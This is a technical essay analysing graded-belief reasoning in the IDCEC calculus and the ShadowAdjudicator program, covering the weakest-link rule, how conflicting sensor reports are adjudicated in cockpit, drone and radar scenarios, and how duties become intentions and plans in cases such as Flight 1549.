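Pollock's theory gives more graded results when the tickets in a lottery have different chances of winning. Suppose ticket 1 has a probability of 0.000001 of winning. If there are nine other tickets, each with a probability of about 0.11, the agent has a much better reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose than that any other ticket will. If there are 9,999 other tickets, each wins with a probability of only about 0.0001. The reasons to believe that the others will lose are then much stronger, and so is the argument that ticket 1 will win. This argument is still too weak to defeat the belief that ticket 1 will lose, but Pollock thinks it should weaken that belief.

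Pollock subtracts the strength of the weaker argument from that of the stronger one. This requires degrees of justification to be real numbers whose differences are meaningful. IDCEC levels indicate only rank, so the calculus can take a minimum, as Pollock does, but cannot subtract.

### Fourteen doorways

The lottery is unusual because the agent knows that one of its beliefs about the tickets is false. Long arguments from uncertain premises can be unreliable even if nothing contradicts them. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes these two kinds of case, the second of which includes the preface paradox.

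Suppose a delivery robot is planning a route through several doorways. Each doorway is clear with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and the designer assigns level 2, "likely", to beliefs with this probability. The robot derives that the whole route is clear.

| Doorways on the route | Probability that all are clear | Level of "the route is clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2 |
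| 14 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 2 |

With fourteen doorways, at least one is more likely than not to be blocked, but the robot still considers it likely that the route is clear. With 45, the robot is wrong nine times out of ten. The levels also give the robot no reason to prefer a route with one doorway to one with 45.

A consistency check does not detect the problem, since all the doorways could be clear. The designer could lower the level by one for every five premises, but the result would depend on how the axioms are written. Fourteen separate axioms would give a lower level than a single axiom stating that all fourteen doorways are clear.

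### Two witnesses

The weakest-link rule overrates long arguments and doesn't increase a conclusion's strength when sources agree. Suppose two witnesses each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the robot initially considers a corridor equally likely to be blocked or clear. Both say that it is blocked. If it is, the probability that both say so is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is clear, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probability that the corridor is blocked is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 percent. A third such witness who agrees raises it to more than 98 percent.

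In IDCEC, each statement leads to a belief at level 1 that the corridor is blocked. The rule returns the lowest level among the premises, so combining these beliefs yields level 1 again, however many witnesses there are. The 2021 adjudicator is a partial exception because its levels depend on how many agents believe a proposition, but it uses these counts to define the levels, not to raise the level of a conclusion in a proof.

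Pollock denies on principle that separate reasons add up in this way. If an agent has two undefeated arguments for a conclusion, Pollock gives the conclusion the strength of the stronger one. In his example, Brown and Smith both report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated. Their agreement is strong evidence if people in their community speak independently, but it makes the report less credible if people there tend to confirm each other's statements only when these are made up. Pollock therefore treats the two reports as a single reason, whose strength depends on how often a claim is true when two people make it.

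This is a good objection to a fixed formula for combining reasons. To handle corroboration in IDCEC, the designer can instead give the robot a level 3 belief that the corridor is blocked if both witnesses say so. The robot hears both statements, so it believes at level 4 that the witnesses made them. By the weakest-link rule, it then believes at level 3 that the corridor is blocked.

The disadvantage is that the designer may need many conditionals. Ten sources can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group may need its own level. The designer can reduce the number of conditionals by grouping similar sources, for example by writing one conditional for any two cameras that face the doorway from different sides.

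### When the minimum is good enough

The probabilities of the premises do not determine the probability that all of them are true. For fourteen premises at 0.95, it can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.95. It is 0.30 if no two premises are ever false together, because the fourteen error probabilities of 0.05 then add up to 0.70. It is 0.95, the best case and the value the weakest-link rule gives, if the premises are either all true or all false.

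The best case is sometimes close to the truth. If fourteen readings come from one camera and the main risk is a dirty lens, they will mostly be right or wrong together, so multiplying their probabilities would make the robot far too doubtful. The minimum is also nearly right if one premise is much weaker than the rest. With one premise at 0.80 and thirteen independent ones at 0.999, the probability that all are true is 0.79.

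Short arguments are fairly safe too, because each level covers a range of probabilities. Suppose level 2 requires a probability of at least 0.80. If four premises each have a probability of 0.95, their error probabilities add up to 0.20, so the probability that all four are true is at least 0.80, however their errors are related. A fifth such premise could lower it to 0.75. A designer who knows the error rates can add them up to find how many premises an argument can have before its level becomes misleading.

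The minimum also has practical advantages. It requires no information about how the premises depend on each other, it stays the same if an argument uses a premise twice, and it makes sense on a scale that only ranks strengths. Possibilistic logic, another formal system for uncertain reasoning, also uses the minimum for conjunctions.

Long arguments that are rated too strong are harder to correct than missing corroboration. A designer can make up for missing corroboration by adding a conditional that provides a stronger argument, but adding a weaker argument does not remove one that is too strong. Even if the robot's records show that all fourteen doorways are rarely clear at once, it can still derive from its fourteen separate beliefs that the route is likely to be clear. The prover itself has to limit how many uncertain premises a conclusion may depend on, or lower the conclusion's level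 when the premises' error rates add up to too much. Either method requires the prover to track the starting beliefs behind each conclusion, which it would also have to do to prevent explosion.

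## Settling conflicting reports

An adjudicator that receives conflicting reports has to decide which of them to believe, and how strongly. Giancola and Bringsjord (2020), in *Reasoning with Inconsistency*, describe such a conflict in a plane's cockpit. Each pilot's display had its own sensors, and a faulty sensor made the flying pilot's display show too high a pitch. The flying pilot concluded that the nose had to come down. The other pilot's display matched the backup instruments. A function that removes clutter from the screens had disabled the one that compares the displays. Giancola and Bringsjord suggest that an automated reasoner could have detected the conflict instantly and sent the other pilot's data to the flying pilot's display.

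The group has tried settling conflicts by comparing the levels of arguments, by counting agents and by weighting sensors. These methods can lead to different conclusions from the same reports.

### ShadowAdjudicator

RAIR Lab's *ShadowAdjudicator* generates arguments in IDCEC and adjudicates between them. It applies the schemata for graded belief itself and passes the purely deductive steps to ShadowProver. Giancola developed its search algorithm for the 2023 dissertation. To decide whether φ is true, any program that follows the IDCEC schemata has to take roughly the following steps.

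1. Assign a level to each starting belief, such as 4 for a percept.
2. Look for sets of beliefs that prove φ, and discard any set that also proves a contradiction.
3. Give each remaining argument the level of its weakest premise.
4. Do the same for ¬φ.
5. Accept the conclusion of the strongest argument.

The last step applies a rule from Giancola and colleagues' 2022 paper that when two beliefs conflict, the one with the higher likelihood prevails. Their agent therefore concludes that Nixon was not a pacifist, because that belief has likelihood level 3 and the opposing belief has level 1.

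In the cockpit case, the same procedure ends in a tie. If the reasoner perceives all three readings, each leads to a belief at level 4, which gives one argument that the pitch is too high and two that it is not. The extra argument makes no difference, because only the strongest argument on each side counts. To get the right answer, a designer has to add an axiom stating that two matching instruments outweigh one. Giancola and Bringsjord present a solution to the cockpit case in OSCAR, Pollock's program, before introducing ShadowAdjudicator.

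### The Monty Hall problem

The group's simplest case of adjudication is the Monty Hall problem, in which the host opens a losing door and the contestant may then switch. Suppose the contestant first picks door 1. There are six cases to consider, since the prize can be behind any of three doors and the contestant can stay or switch. ShadowAdjudicator and ShadowProver find a proof that the contestant wins in three of them:

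- The contestant switches and the prize is behind door 2. The host has to open door 3, which leaves door 2.
- The contestant switches and the prize is behind door 3. The host has to open door 2, which leaves door 3.
- The contestant stays and the prize is behind door 1.

The search fails in the other three cases because the contestant loses. The prize is equally likely to be behind each door, so switching wins with probability 2/3 and staying with probability 1/3.

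The argument for staying is that two doors are left once the host has opened one, so each has a probability of 1/2 and there is no reason to switch. The error is inferring equal probabilities from the number of doors left. Bringsjord and colleagues observe that people usually assert this inference without justification. Under the weakest-link rule, "stay" therefore gets only level 1, "more likely than not", while "switch" gets level 4, "evident".

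A step with a low level has weak support, but it may still be true. Suppose the host does not know where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a donkey. The two remaining doors then have a probability of 1/2 each. The popular opinion is now correct, but it still gets level 1 if its only support is that many people hold it. The information about the host distinguishes the two versions of the game, and the prover has to use it in the case analysis.

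The level also describes confidence in the advice rather than in the outcome. The adjudicator finds it evident that the contestant should switch, although the probability that the prize is behind the other door is only 2/3. Similarly, a robot can be almost sure that one route is the better choice without being sure that the route is clear.

### OSCAR and ASPIC+

OSCAR is built much like ShadowAdjudicator. Pollock put a reasoner for defeasible arguments on top of an efficient prover for first-order logic. OSCAR takes a formula to establish and a list of statements with their strengths. It constructs arguments for and against the formula, then computes separately which ones survive.

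This computation accounts for a kind of conflict that comparing φ with ¬φ misses. One argument *rebuts* another if it supports the opposite conclusion, as when a scanner finds a doorway empty and a camera shows a person in it. An argument *undercuts* another if it attacks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. A report of fog, for example, is a reason not to rely on the camera, but it is not a reason to think the doorway is empty. Pollock's patent, *Architecture for an artificial agent that reasons defeasibly*, criticizes earlier systems for usually recognizing only rebutting.

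The 2022 rule for clashes has the same limitation. A designer can work around it by writing the condition into the premise, as in "if the camera reports a person and the air is clear, a person is there". A report of fog then removes part of the support for the conclusion. But the designer must anticipate every such condition, and the robot needs some reason to believe that the air is clear.

Bringsjord and colleagues object that OSCAR has no inference schemata for its inductive steps, so nobody can check these steps individually. This is too strong, since they mention Pollock's "coarse-grained" schemata for defeasible reasoning in the same passage. Their other objection, which is more important for an adjudicator, is that OSCAR uses first-order logic and so would have to treat belief and knowledge as ordinary predicates. An IDCEC adjudicator can reason about what a drone believes, and about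 what the drone believes a soldier knows.

In ASPIC+, a designer writes strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, and defeasible rules, whose premises only create a presumption in its favor. *Arg2P*, a lightweight program for an ASPIC+-like system, constructs arguments from defeasible rules, which may include statements about duties, and records in a graph which arguments attack which. It then labels the arguments by a standard method that goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In essence, an argument is accepted if all of its attackers are rejected, and rejected if one of them is accepted.

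This lets an argument recover from an attack. Suppose a camera shows a person in a doorway, a scanner finds the doorway empty, and an engineer reports that the scanner is broken. Nothing attacks the engineer's argument, so the program accepts it and rejects the scanner's. The camera's argument then has no attackers left, so the program accepts it too. If an IDCEC adjudicator only compares levels, the camera and the scanner tie at 4. The engineer's report does not break the tie, because it is about the scanner, not the doorway. To use the report, the designer would again have to include "the scanner works" among the premises, and if the adjudicator rejected that premise, it would have to withdraw everything it had derived from it.

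### Two drones and a radar

Bringsjord and colleagues (2021) settle a conflict by counting agents. In their example, a military squad has learned that terrorists may be using an old hospital to prepare an attack, but civilians may still be inside. The adjudicator must determine whether destroying the building would comply with the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful side effects. The only disputed condition of the doctrine, J, is that the good effects of destroying the building would sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

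The reports arrive in this order.

- At t1, the adjudicator learns that a high-altitude drone has detected nobody in the building. With no terrorists inside, destroying it would do no good, so the drone counts as believing ¬J.
- At t2, it learns that a low-altitude drone has a bug and has reported a person who is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator treats this drone as withholding judgment.
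- At t3, wall-penetrating radar shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. The radar counts as believing J.
- At t4, the squad has repaired the low-altitude drone. It sees through a window that the two people are civilians and that the "weapon" is a car engine, so it believes ¬J.

The faulty report is harder to handle than the paper suggests. By closure, an agent that believes a contradiction believes everything, so the adjudicator can derive that the faulty drone believes both J and ¬J rather than withholding belief in either.

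In the 2021 system, belief must outweigh withholding for level 2, and both withholding and disbelief for level 3. Level 4 requires every agent to believe. The printed definition lets one believer match any number of agents who withhold or disbelieve, although the informal explanation refers to *more* agents. The following table gives the published and recomputed levels of ¬J at each step.

| Time | High drone | Low drone | Radar | Published level | Definition as printed | More believers required | More believers, 2017 order |
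|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | ¬J | – | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| t2 | ¬J | withholds | – | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| t3 | ¬J | withholds | J | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| t4 | ¬J | ¬J | J | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The printed definition gives level 3 throughout, because the high drone alone is enough to match every rival. At t1 it would give level 4 if agents that have not yet reported do not count. From t3 on, it also gives J level 3, so the adjudicator would believe equally strongly that the condition holds and that it does not.

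Requiring more believers than rivals is closer to the informal explanation, but under this rule the adjudicator reaches level 1 at t2 and cannot reach level 2. One agent believes ¬J and one withholds, so believers do not outnumber rivals.

The published levels do follow if the designer also restores the 2017 paper's order of comparisons, where believers must outnumber disbelievers for level 2 and withholding agents for level 3. At t2, one believer outnumbers zero disbelievers but not the one agent that withholds, which gives level 2. At t3, there is one agent of each kind, which gives level 1. At t4, two believers outnumber one disbeliever and nobody withholds, which gives level 3. The table was therefore probably computed with the old order and a strict count, and the printed definitions need correcting on both points.

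Even the corrected version reaches the right conclusion partly by luck, because it relies on the high drone's false belief that the building was empty. If that drone had withheld judgment because it could not see anyone, the final count would have been one for J, one for ¬J and one withholding, which would put both J and ¬J at level 1. The adjudicator would then have had no reason to prefer the repaired drone's close look through the window to the radar's blurrier view. Counting agents solves the cockpit case, where two instruments agree against a third, but it ignores the quality of each agent's evidence.

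### The same problem with weighted sensors

In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues returned to a similar building scenario and gave the sensors different weights. Each sensor now uses ARCADIA, the model of human attention, in a simulated grid world. The question is whether the people inside the building and their device pose a threat. A high-altitude drone sees only the building, and dust blocks a low-altitude drone's view, so the adjudicator finds the evidence counterbalanced (level 0). Radar then detects two men around the device, and "threat" rises to level 1. When the dust clears, the low-altitude drone sees that the device is a harmless engine, and "threat" falls to level −2 ("unlikely").

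This version improves on the 2021 one by not treating a failure to see anybody as a belief that nobody is there. It combines the sensors' levels with the following rule. If the high drone believes φ at level h, the radar at level r and the low drone at level l, the adjudicator believes φ at level

max(h/4, r/4, l/2).

After the radar's report, r is 4 and the other two levels are 0, so "threat" gets level 1, as published. (The printed knowledge base has the radar perceiving that there is *no* threat, from which the rule would derive the opposite. This must be a misprint.)

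After the last report, the result depends on which proposition φ stands for. Under the mirror rule, believing "no threat" at strength 4 is the same as believing "threat" at strength −4. Applying the rule to the sensors gives these values.

| φ | High drone | Radar | Low drone | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 | 4 × ¼ = 1 | −4 × ½ = −2 | 1 |
| No threat | 0 | −4 × ¼ = −1 | 4 × ½ = 2 | 2 |

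Level 2 for "no threat" means level −2 for "threat", which is the published result. But the same rule gives "threat" level 1, so the adjudicator believes both that a threat is more likely than not and that it is unlikely. The conflict begins one step earlier, after the radar's report, when the rule gives "no threat" level 0 and "threat" therefore gets both 0 and 1.

The mirror rule as printed covers only the adjudicator, but the adjudicator can reach the published result only if the rule also covers the sensors. To compute a level for "no threat", the adjudicator needs the radar's level for "no threat". The radar perceived a threat, so that level has to come from the mirror rule.

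Adding the 2022 rule for clashes resolves the conflict. The adjudicator believes "threat" at level 1 and "no threat" at level 2, so it keeps the second belief. It has to compare positive levels, because a program that compared 1 and −2 directly would keep "threat". In effect, the adjudicator believes whichever sensor has the strongest weighted report, for or against.

### Where the weights come from

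The weights ¼, ¼ and ½ are part of the adjudicator's background knowledge about this particular situation. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that the low drone's camera overrides the radar because some agents perceive better than others. In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, Pollock allows a human operator who uses a reasoner as a tool to stipulate how good the premises are, taking their source into account, but an agent that reasons on its own has to assign these values itself. The adjudicator in the building study falls between these two cases, since it receives reports on its own but uses weights that its designers chose.

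Multiplying levels treats ranks as if they were evenly spaced, and it gives whole numbers for very few inputs. Of the five positive levels, only 4 gives a whole number when divided by 4, and only 2 and 4 do when divided by 2. The case study avoids fractions because every percept has level 4. If the radar had a poor view and its percept had level 3, its weighted level would be 0.75, which is not on the scale. Rounding this to 1 would make the poor view count as much as a clear one.

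The weights could be based on error rates. Suppose the initial probability of a threat is 50 percent. The radar reports a threat in 80 percent of dangerous scenes and 20 percent of harmless ones. The low drone reports a harmless engine in 90 percent of harmless scenes and 5 percent of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, the probability of a threat rises to 80 percent after the radar's report, then falls to about 18 percent after the drone reports a harmless engine. These results agree well with the published levels.

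Probability and the weighted rule stop agreeing when there are more sensors. If three independent radars had each reported a threat, the probability of a threat would still be about 78 percent after the low drone's report. The weighted rule would still return "unlikely", because the maximum takes only the strongest report on each side. Adding more radars would not change that result, so choosing better weights would not be enough.

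### Arrow's theorem

In their 2021 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues consider the objection that a satisfactory adjudicator is mathematically impossible. The objection is based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about voters who rank three or more options. No method of combining their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
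- If every voter prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank X and Y.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Bringsjord and colleagues reply that Arrow's theorem concerns preferences, while their agents send formulas and arguments. They add that their adjudicator is roughly a dictator in Arrow's sense, but a "benevolent" one that considers what the other agents send.

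The first part of the reply is correct but incomplete, because similar theorems apply to judgments about what is true. The hospital scenario shows the difficulty. The table gives each device's final beliefs. Suppose all three also believe that anyone inside is either a civilian or planning an attack.

| Proposition | High drone | Radar | Low drone | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody is inside. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
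| Somebody inside is planning an attack. | No | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody inside is a civilian. | No | No | Yes | No |

Each device's beliefs are consistent, but the majority's are not. Together, the majority's answers imply that the building contains people who are neither civilians nor attackers, which all three devices rule out. An adjudicator that assigns levels by counting would believe each of these answers at level 3. The high drone and the low drone both believe ¬J, but for incompatible reasons, which a count of their conclusions does not record.

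Bringsjord and colleagues anticipate this version of the objection too, and cite impossibility results by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. They reply that their agents must justify assertions with arguments, so the adjudicator can disregard an assertion if another agent has a stronger argument for a competing one.

This is a promising answer. The theorems about judgments typically require the group to decide each proposition using only the members' beliefs about that proposition. An adjudicator that examines arguments can drop this condition. For example, if it learns that the high drone cannot see through the roof, it can discount everything the drone concluded about who was inside. Bringsjord and colleagues say that their scenario works this way, but its levels depend on how many agents believe J or ¬J, and the strength of the agents' arguments has no effect.

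Calling the adjudicator a dictator does not help, because Arrow's dictator is a voter whose own ranking becomes the group's ranking, while the adjudicator has no vote and forms its belief from the others' reports. Under the 2024 rule, the low-altitude drone is something like a dictator. As long as every percept has level 4 and the adjudicator keeps the stronger belief, the drone's percept prevails on any question where it perceives an answer, even if the other two sensors disagree. This keeps the adjudicator consistent on those questions, but only by ignoring the other evidence.

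### Checks that may never finish

ShadowAdjudicator can combine beliefs only if they do not prove a contradiction. In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find any proof that exists, but if there is none, the search may go on forever, and no general method can determine when to stop it. In second-order logic, which some cognitive calculi include, no method is even guaranteed to find every proof that exists. A search can therefore show that beliefs are inconsistent by finding a contradiction, but it cannot in general show that they are consistent.

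Bringsjord and colleagues compare their use of time limits to *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting a solution that is good enough. They aim to succeed on particular problems, even though no program can solve every problem of that kind.

Stopping an ordinary proof search early is fairly safe, because the agent may miss a conclusion but does not draw a false one. When a consistency check stops early, the program must treat the beliefs as either consistent or inconsistent. If it treats them as consistent, it may derive a conclusion from premises that contradict each other. If it treats them as inconsistent, it may be unable to combine beliefs that are in fact consistent, since the check never finishes for many consistent sets. In either case, the agent's beliefs can depend on the speed of its computer. For example, if unfinished checks count as consistent, a contradiction that takes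 four seconds to find will block an argument when the time limit is five seconds, but not when it is three.

This also affects the claim that another program can check every inference. Bringsjord and colleagues reject the defeasible rules of ASPIC+ because they want inductive steps to be as easy to check as deductive ones. But a program can easily check whether an argument applies a given defeasible rule correctly. On this point, their objection applies more to IDCEC, because a checker would have to confirm that the premises do not prove a contradiction, and a finished argument contains no evidence of this.

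For many robots, a restricted language would solve the problem. If a robot has to reason only about a fixed list of doorways, sensors and times, a program can replace a statement about every doorway with one statement for each doorway, and check the resulting formulas in a finite number of steps. The check may still be slow, and it would not cover arbitrary formulas about what other agents believe. But the robot could use the restricted language for its sensor reports and the full calculus only for questions that need it.

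### Run times and what the tests compare

No run in the 2024 case studies took longer than three seconds, well under the time limits. The earlier hospital scenario was slightly slower. ShadowProver took 3.52 seconds to derive the high drone's belief, 3.82 for the faulty low drone's, 2.88 for the radar's and 2.87 for the repaired drone's. The four runs took about 13 seconds in total, which may be acceptable for a squad watching a building but not for a car approaching a pedestrian. The runs cover only the adjudicator's reasoning about what the devices believe, and Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they implemented only part of the reasoning in this scenario.

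These times are little help in predicting how long larger problems would take. The building contains a handful of people and one device, and each sensor contributes one or two reports. A delivery robot might receive thousands of percepts in an hour. Each additional belief doubles the number of sets that a program might have to search.

The software does not seem to have changed much since the dissertation, and no later public version appears to exist. ShadowAdjudicator depends on a copy of ShadowProver that the RAIR Lab archived in October 2023, making it read-only. According to the installation instructions in ShadowProver's main repository, the prover requires Java 8, released in 2014, and has failed to work on newer versions. The lab's website lists ShadowProver and OSCAR in its menu of reasoners, but not ShadowAdjudicator.

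The published cases are demonstrations, and none compares ShadowAdjudicator with another system. In the 2024 building case, a two-line program would reach the same verdict at every step by accepting the low-altitude drone's report when the drone can see the device and the radar's report otherwise. The case therefore cannot show that adjudicating arguments is better than ranking the sensors. A more informative experiment would simulate many buildings with known contents, vary the sensors' error rates, and count how often the adjudicator is wrong. The same reports could be given to a majority vote, an ASPIC+ program and a probabilistic model for comparison. Tests where the best sensor is wrong and several weaker ones are right would be especially useful, because the 2024 rule always follows the best sensor in such cases.

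## Moving from graded beliefs to duties and plans

A robot's conclusions about a doorway or a runway affect what it does. DCEC links belief to action through a schema that derives intentions from duties.

### From a duty to an intention

Recall that O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, given φ, agent a ought to see to it that χ. The schema has three premises:

- B(a, t, φ): the agent believes that the condition φ holds.
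- B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)): the agent believes that it has the duty.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): the agent really has the duty.

The conclusion is K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)), which means that the agent knows it intends χ. In DCEC, whatever an agent knows is true, so the agent does intend χ.

The schema requires the duty to be real, so an agent does not act on a duty it only imagines. However, the condition that triggers the duty does not have to be true. A robot that mistakes a coat for a person will therefore intend to stop, which is harmless. But a robot with a duty to break down a door if somebody is trapped behind it could do serious damage if it falsely believes somebody is there.

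Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use this schema in their 2017 trolley simulations. The agent knows it is in the trolley situation. It has a duty to save the two people on the track and believes it has this duty. The prover then derives the intention to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the duty directly into the axioms. They would prefer the agent to derive it from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects explicitly to save the people.

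This duty concerns an outcome, that neither person is ever dead. The printed grammar of DCEC allows only duties that concern an action happening or not happening, so the example goes beyond it. An agent with such a duty also has to work out which actions would bring about the outcome.

The schema does not account for whether the agent can succeed. In the same paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord observe that most rational people do not intend to win a million dollars, even if they would like to, because they know it is out of reach. They conclude that intentions depend at least on utility and on the perceived probability of success. But an agent that reasons by their schema will intend to save both people even if it is certain that it cannot.

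A neighboring schema, as Bringsjord and colleagues printed it in 2024, makes this worse by implying that an agent that intends an action perceives that the action happens. This makes some sense for simple movements, which agents usually observe as they carry them out. But in DCEC perception yields knowledge, and knowledge yields truth, so the prover can derive that every intended action happens. For example, a pilot's intention to land on the runway is enough to prove that the plane lands there. By the percept rule, the pilot also believes this at level 4 ("evident"), however weak the beliefs behind the intention were. A designer should drop this schema or restrict it to movements that the agent can make at will, such as moving a lever.

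### The level at which a duty applies

The duty schema has no levels in either the 2021 or the 2024 paper. Both printed grammars allow levels on beliefs, and the 2021 grammar also allows them on knowledge, but neither allows them on obligations or intentions. The 2024 paper prints only some of the IDCEC schemata, so the full calculus may include a graded duty schema.

On a strict reading, the printed rules never let a graded belief trigger a duty, because none of them turns it into the plain belief that the schema requires. If another robot reports a person in the doorway, the delivery robot believes this at level 1 and forms no intention to stop. If its own camera detects a person, the older DCEC rules derive knowledge from perception and plain belief from knowledge, so the robot intends to stop in fog or clear air, regardless of the levels.

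A designer could instead treat a belief at any positive level as plain belief. The delivery robot would then stop when another robot reported a person, but a rescue robot would also break down a door based only on a rumor.

A better solution is to give each duty its own minimum level θ. The agent then forms the intention only if it believes the condition at level θ or higher. This rule only compares levels, which an ordinal scale allows.

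Giancola's example of a car accelerating toward a red light shows why θ has to vary. Waiting delays the other driver by only a few seconds, while a collision could kill someone, so that driver should wait even if the car will probably stop. For this duty, θ should be far below the midpoint of the scale, perhaps at −3 ("overwhelmingly unlikely"). For breaking down a door, a θ of 2 might be more appropriate.

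A low minimum can also fail when the robot knows nothing about the other car. The robot may then have no belief at any level about whether the car will stop, so it does not reach even −3, although this is when it most needs to be careful. The designer could restate the duty as "wait unless it is evident that the other car will stop". But to apply the schema, the robot would then have to believe that it lacks a particular belief, and no printed schema lets it infer this. Giving unperceived propositions level 0, as the 2024 building study does, helps because 0 is above −3.

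### Flight 1549

The group's main study of duties under uncertainty, published in 2020 and again in 2022, concerns US Airways Flight 1549. On January 15, 2009, the Airbus A320, carrying 150 passengers, flew into a flock of birds and lost almost all thrust in both engines, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes how the pilots turned back toward LaGuardia Airport and tried several times to restart the engines, then ditched in the Hudson River about 8.5 miles from the airport. Everyone survived, though one crew member and four passengers were seriously injured.

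In the study, the agent must maximize its likelihood of fulfilling its obligation to protect the people on board, although it has conflicting beliefs about whether the plane can reach a runway. Two arguments are inconsistent if the formulas they assert jointly lead to a contradiction. The method combines graded beliefs and argumentation with a planner called Spectra, and the agent uses it to choose the Hudson as a landing area.

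Spectra builds on STRIPS, a classic approach to planning. In STRIPS, a state of the world is a set of formulas. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it. Each action also has a list of formulas it adds to the state and a list it deletes. Ditching, for example, might have the precondition that the plane can reach the river. It would add "the plane is on the water" and delete "the plane is in the air". The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the goal holds.

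Ordinary STRIPS has no degrees of belief, so an action always works if its preconditions hold. The following example shows how an agent could add degrees of belief using the 2024 rules. The levels are chosen for illustration.

1. A controller states that the plane can reach the runway. By the testimony rule, the agent believes this at level 1.
2. The agent reads its altitude and speed from its instruments (level 4). It believes at level 2 that a plane this low and slow cannot glide to the runway. By the weakest-link rule, it concludes at level 2 that it cannot reach the runway.
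3. The stronger belief prevails, so the agent rejects any plan that involves reaching the runway.
4. The agent believes at level 4 that it can reach the river, and at level 2 that the people on board will survive if it ditches there. The river plan therefore has level 2, and the agent chooses it.

In this example, a designer has to give the planner the duty, the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a level for each general belief, such as the one about gliding. The planner also needs some way to recognize a river as a place to land, which is much harder than choosing the river once it is on the list of landing places. The Flight 1549 study explicitly leaves aside what kind of creativity this recognition takes.

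In their 2021 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues respond to the general complaint about handcrafted knowledge. They plan to connect their reasoners to existing knowledge databases, and suggest that an agent could also generate new knowledge by reasoning about its percepts. Either could reduce the work of writing axioms, but the agent would still need a justified level for the belief that people survive a ditching.

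The actual outcome is weak evidence for that level. Rosenkrans (2010) reports that the NTSB agreed with the public that lucky circumstances had helped everyone survive. Only about 10 of the 150 passengers retrieved life vests themselves after the impact. In less favorable conditions, the same decision could have led to many deaths.

### Choosing the likeliest plan

The Rensselaer doctoral thesis *Towards automated planning and goal recognition under qualitative uncertainty* describes planning with ranked likelihoods as often under-investigated. It distinguishes this from planning with known probabilities and from planning with only a list of possible situations.

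The weakest-link rule can rank plans in the wrong order. Suppose one plan has a single uncertain step, which works with probability 0.85 and has level 2. Another has ten independent steps, each of which works with probability 0.97 and has level 3. The agent prefers the ten-step plan because its weakest step has the higher level, but that plan is more likely to fail, since the probability that all ten steps work is only 0.74.

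Even with perfect probabilities, the likeliest way to satisfy a duty may not be the best plan. Consider a duty to ensure that everyone on a plane survives, and two plans for landing it:

| Plan | Everyone survives | Otherwise | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 150 people die | 60 |
| B | 50% | 5 people die | 2.5 |

Plan A is more likely to satisfy the duty, but plan B is clearly better. An agent that only maximizes the likelihood of success treats five deaths and 150 deaths as the same failure.

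The wording of the duty also matters. The ditching of Flight 1549 satisfied a duty to keep everyone on board alive, but not a duty to prevent serious injuries. Neither duty covers people on the ground, whom the plane could have killed if it had fallen short of a runway in a densely populated city. A designer could add duties to cover these cases, but the agent would then need a way to choose between a plan that is better for the passengers and one that is better for people on the ground.

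Flight 1549 suits the method because the plane had to come down somewhere, whereas most robots have the option of doing nothing. A delivery robot that maximizes the likelihood of never hitting anyone will stay in its charging station. To get it to move, the designer has to add a duty to deliver parcels and specify how much risk is acceptable per delivery.

### Weighing likelihood against harm

A robot that has probabilities can settle such questions by comparing expected harms (probability times size). Suppose a robot can brake hard, which will certainly damage its cargo (a harm of 10), or drive on and risk a collision, which is unlikely but would do more harm. Suppose also that "unlikely" could mean anything from 5 to 20 percent.

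| Harm of a collision | Expected harm at 5% | Expected harm at 20% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 8 | Drive on |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | Depends on the probability |
| 1,000 | 50 | 200 | Brake |

If a collision would do a harm of 100, the robot should drive on when the probability of a collision is 5 percent and brake when it is 20 percent. The two choices are equally good at 10 percent. The robot holds the same belief at the same level at both 5 and 20 percent, so the level cannot determine what it should do.

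The table also shows that a rough probability range is often sufficient. With a range of 5 to 20 percent, the robot can decide without further information unless the harm of a collision is between 50 and 200. For harms between those values, it could err on the side of caution by assuming 20 percent. But using such ranges requires the designer to link levels to probabilities, which IDCEC does not do. If "unlikely" means only "less likely than not, but not overwhelmingly so", the robot has no probability to multiply by the harm.

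A defender of levels might reply that the harms are as hard to measure as the probabilities. If nobody can say whether a collision is ten times as bad as damaged cargo, it is misleading to calculate as if they could. Safety engineers often handle this with a risk matrix, a table that sorts risks by likelihood and severity and gives a response for each combination. A robot could use one with IDCEC levels, since looking up a level in a table requires no arithmetic.

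This approach is workable, and the people responsible for the robot can inspect and debate every entry in the table. However, each entry covers a range of cases. The entry for an unlikely collision with a harm of 100 gives the same answer at a probability of 5 percent as at 20 percent, so it will be wrong for one of them.

### Double effect under uncertainty

The doctrine of double effect also requires numbers, because an action's net good must exceed a threshold γ. In the 2017 trolley simulations, each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5. Switching the trolley saves two people and kills one. Counting each death once and comparing the result with doing nothing gives a net good of 1, which exceeds γ.

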